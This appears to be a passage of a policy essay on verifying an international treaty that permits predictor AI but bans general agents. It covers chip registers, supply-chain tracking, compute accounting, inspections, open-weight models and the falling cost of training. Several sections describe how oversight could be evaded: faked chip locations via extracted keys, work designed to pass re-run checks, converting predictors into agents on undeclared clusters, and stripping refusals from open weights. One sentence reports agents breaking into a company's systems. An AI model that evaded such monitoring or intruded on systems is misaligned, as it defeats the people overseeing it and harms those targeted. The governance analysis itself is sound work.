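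In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware if trends continued, so monitoring it would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. The monitoring costs are the planners' own estimates for equipment that is still under development.

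Kokotajlo also wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal fails. Otherwise both sides could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when they stopped. A predictor-only regime would have the same problem for longer, because every data centre built to serve predictors could later run agents.

Plan A doesn't ban agents. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause when the systems are about as good as the best human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president could not simply order the necessary changes, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and the courts rule on property claims. This objection concerns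 the plan's politics, so the inspection methods could still be useful in a different agreement.

### Declaring the data centres

Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared site. The government would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, along with the connections between them, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a company couldn't report working chips as broken and secretly ship them elsewhere.

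Private owners could keep their large data centres. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably resist inspection because of what it could reveal. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites.

Arms control gives some reason to think that chips could be monitored. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1991 START treaty to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But a data centre is harder to check than a missile silo, which has one obvious use, because the same data centre can forecast rainfall one day and train an agent the next.

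Once the chips are on the register, inspectors need to check that they stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could count the chips in person and install cameras, and could start immediately if governments let them in. Each chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Frankfurt within two thousandths of a second must be within about 300 kilometres of it. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

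### Tracing chips from the factory

Very few companies can make AI chips, which makes it easier for inspectors to track them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China has a growing supply chain of its own, so its cooperation would be essential.

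Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several modest buildings could replace one large one. If a crate of chips went missing, inspectors would have a warning before anyone had plugged the chips in.

Existing export controls show how many chips tracking can miss. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

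A treaty might do much better, because both governments would help find the chips. But inspectors would start with many chips whose paperwork was false or missing. Plan A relies partly on customer records to find chips outside the giant data centres, and those records are least reliable for smuggled goods.

This problem would shrink over time, because AI chips usually work for only a few years and a hidden stock would gradually lose its value if nobody could replace it. Over thirty years, controlling the factories would therefore matter more than having a perfect count on the first day. The MIRI draft reflects this by making manufacturing equipment harder to transfer than chips. Otherwise a country could join, build its own chip industry with other members' equipment, and withdraw. The leading members could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

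### Confirming what a declared site runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, examines how inspectors could check large-scale computing without exposing anyone's secrets. Inspectors would need to confirm that the declared work is genuine and accounts for everything the chips did. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one need not undermine the others. The table adds on-site inspection, which Scher and Thiergart discuss.

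| Layer | What inspectors learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing, from its own logs | Some versions are common, but hard security problems remain | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
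| Sensors and re-running of work | Whether power use and repeated samples fit the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs trusted computers and new methods | An operator might design work to pass the repeat test |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present and whether they stay there | Could start immediately | Governments must grant physical access |
| Whistleblowers | What staff have seen | Ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
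| Interviews | Whether staff accounts are consistent | Simple, with precedents | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | What agencies find through spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use already for other purposes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors and repeated samples support what researchers call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares work that used 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm all of it. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under MIRI's limit for a new model but seven times its limit for retraining an existing one. Inspectors therefore have to judge the gap by its absolute size, since a 3% gap matters more in a large data centre than in a small one.

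To check the declared work, inspectors could repeat a random sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If an operator has falsified a share f of the tasks, and inspectors repeat n of them, then

chance of catching at least one false task = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of tasks are false, repeating a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one false task. This catches the cheating only if repeating a false task always exposes it, which may not be true. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results even when no one is cheating, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem.

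Scher and Thiergart favour a method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. Chips training a model have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a group of chips running a finished model (inference) can just take in a question and send out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer questions, but it could not usefully join a large training run spread over many groups. This would require only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody replaced the cables.

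Estimates of when this would be ready differ. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although one design for a tamper-resistant monitoring processor might take less than two. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, considers it possible to verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides trust. Plan A's one to two years is therefore at the optimistic end. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance sooner. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification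 measures.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them using satellite images and building permits. The leading system projected for 2030 would use as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. But the public data used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers.

Intelligence agencies can do better than public researchers. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The work chips do per watt has also been growing by about 34% a year. If that continued for ten years, a hidden site could do the same work with about a nineteenth of the electricity, and would be much harder to spot by its power use or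 heat. This is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips.

When inspectors suspect a site, they can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the inspection first needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that others may treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of cheating, but a refusal would not show them what was in the building.

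Whistleblowers matter most when the other methods fail. The MIRI draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. A secret project with thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, but turning a stolen predictor into an agent might need only a few people, who would probably know and trust one another.

No search will find everything, so the regime also has to decide how much hidden computing it can tolerate. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total in 2025, the total was about 2 million. Plan A's 98.5% would leave about 30,000 of those unaccounted for. If the owners could run those chips together, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over nine hours.

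The planners accept such a remainder because the hidden project would be falling behind. The declared projects in Plan A have far more chips and keep building better AI, and the planners calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A predictor-only regime would have no declared agents to stay ahead of the hidden ones. Its excellent predictors would help its members defend themselves, but the decade calculated for Plan A doesn't apply to them. They would need to find a larger share of the chips or have some other way to respond.

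### Banning research or publishing it

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them, and better methods reduce that need. The two plans respond to this problem in opposite ways. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on spreading training over unmonitored sites. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so they think tracking many of them may be feasible.

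Plan A would instead make companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the testing organization METR, explains why an auditor would want this. METR recently investigated risks at several AI companies by sending them questions. It had to justify each question by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail, and the companies could remove information from the published result. The blogger's friend compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

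Publication would be especially useful for enforcing a training rule, because outsiders could look for forbidden rewards in the code. They might also find mistakes the company missed. Several companies have reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning, which developers try to avoid, so even an honest declaration may be wrong.

But publication also spreads better methods to people outside the regime. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict such knowledge to vetted people. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, since each could then run it secretly. Kokotajlo added that limits on what researchers may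 tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A tries to slow such discoveries without forbidding researchers to share them.

A predictor-only regime may do best to divide the information. Companies could publish what an inspector needs to recognize forbidden training, such as the form of the reward and how they chose between saved versions of the model, and show the details that make training cheaper only to inspectors. It is doubtful that anyone could separate the two cleanly, because a training program contains both. The METR author also thinks full publication would be very hard to achieve, since companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and expects the world to end up with a narrower system of outside audits.

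### Why a full count would not find an agent

An inspector might locate every chip, account for every chip-hour, and correctly certify that a site did nothing except answer questions with an approved predictor. A customer could still have used those answers to run a general agent by connecting them to a scaffold on the customer's own computer.

Limiting the chips' outside connections would not help, because the low-bandwidth connection that lets predictors answer questions also lets agents run. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They could accept this because they did not think the AI of August 2025 could obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. A predictor-only regime would have to solve the harder problem of verifying what existing AIs do from the start.

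MIRI's training limits would not reliably catch the conversion of a predictor into an agent either. Suppose the predictor took 10^24 FLOP to train. If agent training makes up 1% of a finished agent's total training compute, the conversion takes about 10^22 FLOP, or a week on 16 H100s that nobody has to declare. If it makes up 10%, the conversion takes about 80 days on the same chips. The longer run would break MIRI's limit on further training, but inspectors would not be watching such a small cluster.

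### The methods that come nearest

Existing proposals come closest to checking how a developer trained the predictor. Baker and colleagues aim to let inspectors establish which model, data and code an operator used, so that they can run whatever tests the rules require. The MIRI draft adds a whitelist of approved training methods. A predictor-only regime could put consequence-invariant training on the list and leave out rewards for completing tasks. Inspectors would read the training code, then rerun random stretches of the training from saved versions of the model to confirm that the code produced the weights. They would still have to ask staff how the company chose between finished models.

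Confidential computing is the best candidate for checking the software on the site itself. It is a security feature of some chips that can restrict them to running code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart discuss it as a way to test a model without revealing its weights, and to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. It could also show that the approved predictor runs inside an approved scaffold with no tools and no memory between questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Even a perfect version would not show the inspector what happens to an answer after it leaves the building.

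To learn about that, she would have to monitor how people use the service. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a very secure data centre and watching it closely. AI companies already examine conversations for signs that someone is trying to build a biological weapon. A regime could also examine them for signs of an agent, such as a long series of messages that each contain the result of the last action and a request for the next step.

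But ordinary work can look similar. A chemist also reports the result of an experiment and asks which one to try next. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 belong to agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Any search for something rare has this problem. Inspectors could look first at the busiest users, but a patient operator could slow down or spread the work over several accounts.

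### What researchers would have to invent

A better detector would rely on an agent's need to see the result of one step before it chooses the next. Many legitimate customers don't have this need. A hospital that wants forecasts for 10,000 patients, for example, can send all its questions before it sees any answers. A service could sell bulk answers freely to customers who send all their questions first, and limit step-by-step use to identified people at about human reading speed. This would slow agents down a great deal but wouldn't stop them, because a single answer can contain a detailed plan with instructions for whatever might go wrong.

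Inspectors could also look at the places where agents act. A bank or a laboratory that accepts orders from software could ask for proof that a person had approved each order. The proof would have to be hard to fake and show that the person had considered the order, ideally without revealing who the person was.

The regime would need to measure reliably how much further training it takes to turn a predictor into an agent, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether its limit on that training was low enough. MIRI chose its limit of 10^23 FLOP to prevent large changes to existing models, not to stop someone from turning a predictor into an agent. Testers could train predictors of several sizes inside a guarded site, try to turn each into an agent, and set the limit well below the smallest amount of training that succeeded. They would have to repeat the tests as methods improved. If a scaffold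 alone could turn some predictors into agents, no limit on training would be low enough, and the regime would have to depend on controlling access to predictors.

Narrow agents are also difficult to check because many run outside data centres. An inspector would need to know that a delivery robot's computer contains a program for delivering parcels and not a general agent. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, particularly weapons. Limits on the size of onboard chips might help with cheap robots, though a robot with a good radio connection could get its instructions from elsewhere.

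Software could do some of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might inspect sensitive material and report only whether it had found a violation. In a predictor-only regime, that system could be a predictor that estimates the probability that a series of questions came from an agent. Both sides would first have to agree to trust it, and after a false alarm a person would still have to read someone's private questions.

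Privacy is a bigger problem for a predictor-only regime than for plans that only track chips. Critics of Plan A compared its chip rules to a global panopticon, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. His case is good as long as inspectors look mainly at data centres. But a predictor-only regime would have to look for agents in customers' conversations with AI, which Kokotajlo wants to keep private even though he wants research to be open. The regime could monitor only predictors whose weights had stayed inside guarded sites, because someone with a copy could run it on a cluster too small to declare, without using a monitored service.

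## Dealing with open-weight models and cheaper training

The weights of some general agents are already public and governments can't recall them, so a predictor-only regime would have to coexist with those agents. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Even if nobody published another set of weights, a developer with a cluster below the declaration threshold could train a better model each year.

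### Agents already in circulation

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the Belarusian site kv.by, gives its score as 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading closed model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that Moonshot had released the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which widens the gap from three points to ten if both scores come from the same version of the index.

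K3.1 Pro can do so many kinds of work that the regime would have to class it as a general agent. The Chinese site IT之家 lists its results in programming, finance, law and office work in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Two open-weight rivals, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each scored about 42%. But K3.1 Pro scored only 23.7% on a test of legal work. Users also rated it lower than its benchmark scores would suggest. In blind votes that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported for late November, it came 27th, five places below its predecessor, though the difference was within the margin of error.

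Customers can already do profitable work with open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

A company that serves a closed model can watch how people use it, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. A ban on possessing the weights would still have some effect, because most companies would comply and the big download sites would remove the files. But the compressed weights of K3.1 Pro are about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

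These agents would break the regime's rule but would not necessarily make the regime fail the thirty-year test. For as long as the regime exists, every government, company and criminal group will be able to do at least what the models now in circulation can do.

### How far open models lag

How high the floor is depends on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months on its own index of general capability. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months.

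Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

AISI measured the lag only in hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Most open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI warned that its tests did not measure other abilities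 or show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

Later tests suggest that the gap in hacking ability has not closed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading American models.

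If governments banned general agents tomorrow, people could still use open-weight models roughly as capable as the best closed agents were six months to a year ago. If governments spent two years negotiating the ban first, that level would rise by about two years of progress, and possibly by more if companies rushed to publish models before the deadline.

### What a small cluster can run

The largest open-weight models need a lot of memory. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the compressed weights alone would fill 18 of them, slightly more than the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside declared sites. This limit offers little protection, because the draft counts chips by computing power, and Nvidia's H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s would be enough to hold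 the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters, which would fit on five H100s at the same compression. To keep existing agents off undeclared clusters, a regime would have to limit memory as well as computing power.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. In the data behind Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026, about the same as Anthropic's flagship of the previous August. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 18 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The same doubts about public benchmarks apply here, and compression makes a model somewhat worse. Even so, inspectors who looked only for data-centre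 chips would miss a growing number of useful agents.

### Whether safeguards in published weights last

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. AISI reports that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times. In the joint test, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without objecting.

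Removing dangerous material from the training data should be harder to undo, because the model then lacks the knowledge. Moonshot tried this with the published version of K3.1 Pro, removing hacking data and exercises from both stages of its training. kv.by reports that on Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered software flaws, the original version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The published version was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, presumably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Users can also train the published version on the missing material.

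This evidence affects whether the regime could let companies publish predictors. Scientist AI's check for harmful answers is part of the scaffold, so anyone who had the weights could leave it out. The developers would have to make the weights themselves hard to train into an agent. Removing examples of agents from the training data might slow that conversion, but a predictor must still learn a great deal about how people pursue goals to predict them well.

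### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty, partly because researchers use the term for different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) looked at the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two other estimates, a factor of 3 a year and a factor of 4 a year. The estimate of 4 is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

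Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range. The computation needed for a given capability becomes "several times" smaller each year, and possibly ten times smaller or more, so a factor of 6 is a reasonable middle value. Relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms.

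The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which a MIRI researcher wrote in December 2025. He grouped models by benchmark score and worked out how quickly the computation needed to reach each score had fallen. His headline figure was 60 times a year, and the median across the groups was 16. For the following year he expected about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

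His number is higher partly because it measures catching up. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others can learn from its published methods, hire its staff, or train a small model on the answers of its large one, which researchers call distillation. Benchmark scores also reflect everything a developer does after the main stage of training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. The 2024 estimate leaves out this later work.

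Some of the difference may be error. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the figures too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks and the test questions are more likely to have leaked into their training data. The result also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same six and a half months later with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. Extrapolating from this pair would imply that the compute needed for a given score falls more than 3,000-fold a year, which is implausible. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its ability. GPT-5, released a month after it, scored slightly higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25.

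Under a predictor-only regime, the catching-up rate matters more at first, because a secret project would be trying to repeat what companies had done before the ban, not to extend the frontier.

### An example with sixteen chips

Suppose someone trains for a year on 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at ordinary precision, and in practice a developer might use 40% of that.

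FLOP in a year = 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23

A training run of the size estimated for Grok 4 is about 2,500 times larger. If nothing changed except the methods, the owner of the 16 chips would be able to reproduce the result after

years = log(2,500) ÷ log(yearly fall in the computation needed)

The table also gives the times for a 29-fold gap, which separates the same cluster from Kimi K2.5.

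| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years to close a 2,500-fold gap | Years to close a 29-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 times | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 16 times | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 times | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The MIRI draft's own figures are based on each chip doing 2.5 times as much work, which is possible with less precise arithmetic. The same assumption would shorten the times in the middle column by ten months at the slowest rate and by less than three months at the fastest.

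Every figure in the table is far below thirty years. Even at the slowest rate, if a regime never changed its limits, unmonitored clusters would be able to repeat the largest run in the example by the regime's eighth year. A cluster owner who started with downloaded weights could skip most of the training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computation at that stage than before, and the model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 13% to 65.7%.

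### Reasons the gap might close more slowly

The calculation assumes that a better method reduces the computation needed for huge and small training runs by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Its experiments suggest that the largest gains came from a few changes that help more as the run gets bigger. Most of the progress came from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from later improvements in how developers balance a model's size against its data. For a run of about 10^22 FLOP, the switch to the transformer alone made training an estimated 352 times more efficient. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods may have brought a total gain of only 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

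Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead people who measure progress. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small run and a hundred times as efficient in a large one. As companies build bigger clusters, its advantage grows from twofold to a hundredfold, and researchers seem to be making a steady stream of discoveries. If computing power had stayed the same, most of that apparent progress would not have happened.

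A small actor under the regime would have a fixed amount of computing power, so it might gain much less than the table suggests. But 16 H100s running for a year deliver 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the scale at which the paper found its large gains, so the actor would already have most of the benefit of the transformer. It might miss later methods that only help in runs a thousand times as large.

A freeze on general agents would also leave open-weight developers with no new closed agents to distil answers from or imitate. Their catching-up rate would probably fall towards the slower rate at which researchers find things out for themselves. Limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft, could lower it further.

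Work on predictors would still make agents cheaper to train, because a better network design, a cleaner dataset or a more efficient way to use chips would help with both. If Epoch AI is right that better data drives most of the progress, Scientist AI could be an especially good source of such data, since its developers would separate measurements and proofs from mere claims on an enormous scale. Customers could distil the predictor by buying millions of its answers and training their own model on them. That model would gain the predictor's knowledge of the world, but not the ability to act, which the predictor lacks. Customers could also ask the predictor which changes to a training method would save the most computation.

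A 2,500-fold gap would last thirty years only if methods improved by a factor of no more than 1.3 a year, because 1.3 multiplied by itself thirty times is about 2,600. The paper's estimate for tiny training runs, 20-fold in ten years, is almost the same yearly rate, but its estimates for large runs are all much higher. The regime could therefore rely on fixed limits only if progress turned out to depend almost entirely on increasing scale, or if governments suppressed most of the research.

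### What governments could do about it

The most urgent step is to end the open release of models above a set level of capability, because models released in the meantime can't be recalled. Testers would have to measure that level after trying to remove the safeguards and retrain the model, for the reasons above. People would lose substantial benefits under the ban. AISI notes that open-weight models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without the supplier changing it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work. Supporters of open release also argue that it helps people protect themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

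Smaller countries may object that a ban would leave them dependent on a few American and Chinese companies, but the ban would need almost every country to join. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, they guess the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Someone in a third country could then publish the resulting model. The US government's current voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

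Governments could also lower the training thresholds on a schedule, so that the strongest model anyone may train without supervision stays about equally capable. This would be little burden at first, and the MIRI draft would already let its members change the thresholds. But the limits would soon cover ordinary users. If training methods become 3 times more efficient each year, the monitoring threshold would have to fall from 10^22 to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in five years, and a single H100 can do that much computation in a little over a day. The 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip in about two and a half years. By then inspectors would be supervising universities, small firms and hobbyists, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A fixed schedule would also depend on a guess about how fast methods improve. If it were based on a factor of 3 a year and the true factor were 16, the thresholds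 would be far too high within a year.

Limiting chip production avoids the need to watch so many people. If it left a secret project with a tenth of the chips it could otherwise get, the project would need another 2.1 years at the slowest rate of progress, but only ten more months if progress were 16-fold a year. A cap would also limit how many copies of an existing agent people could run, so it is more useful than these delays alone would imply. It would raise prices for everyone who wanted to use predictors, since they need the same chips, and this would hurt poor countries most. The limit would also have to cover gaming cards, or secret projects would turn to those. Chipmakers would object strongly.

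Restricting the publication of new methods addresses the cause directly. A rule that turned a 3-fold yearly improvement into a 1.7-fold one would double the time in the first row of the table to about 14 years. It would also slow science, including work on medicine and on making predictors safe, and reduce public scrutiny of the companies involved. How well such a rule would work depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mainly from better data, companies could guard their datasets much as they guard weights. If it comes from a rare change of design such as the transformer, a handful of ideas that fit in a few pages would have to stay secret, and one leak could undo years of restraint. Since predictors and agents share most of these ideas, an author could also truthfully say that a paper was only about predictors.

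None of these measures removes the agents already in circulation, so governments would also have to strengthen the defenses of likely targets, such as hospitals, power grids, banks and the companies that make DNA to order. This needs no treaty and would be worthwhile even if the regime failed. But these organizations are often short of money and staff, and they would have to keep spending on defense permanently. A critic quoted in The Next Web points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

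Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Anyone who publishes a fix before distributing it now has to assume that attackers will use an open-weight agent to study it before users get the update.

Defenders now get some warning, because closed models reach a dangerous skill months before open ones and trusted organizations can use them to prepare. Under the regime, defenders would lose that warning because there would be no closed general agents. Predictors could search code for flaws, but defenders would also lose tools such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that it found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. The regime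 could license a system like that as a narrow agent and guard its weights, although hacking, like programming, is hard to count as a single domain.

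## Meeting commercial demand without general agents

Published weights and cheaper training would make it possible for people to break the regime, and commercial demand would give them a reason to. Companies already pay for AI that does work on its own. The regime would have to take that product off the market and keep it off, even as the predictors it could be built from improve every year. How hard this would be depends on how much more an agent is worth than a predictor used by a person.

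### Why customers might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that AI which acts will be more commercially successful and more intelligent than AI which only informs people.

The market argument is that an agent is worth more because nobody has to carry out each step. People who ask a map service for directions really want to arrive. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some of the steps get faster:

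largest possible speed-up from better AI = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. By the same rule, the reward for removing the person grows as software gets faster. If software needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check the result and act on it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If better software cuts the nine hours to six minutes, removing the person makes the job eleven times faster. Predictors would keep improving under the regime, so the temptation to remove the person would grow.

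The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess suits the argument unusually well because its rules are complete and everyone agrees on who won. A person may stay useful for longer in a purchasing department, where the goals are harder to state.

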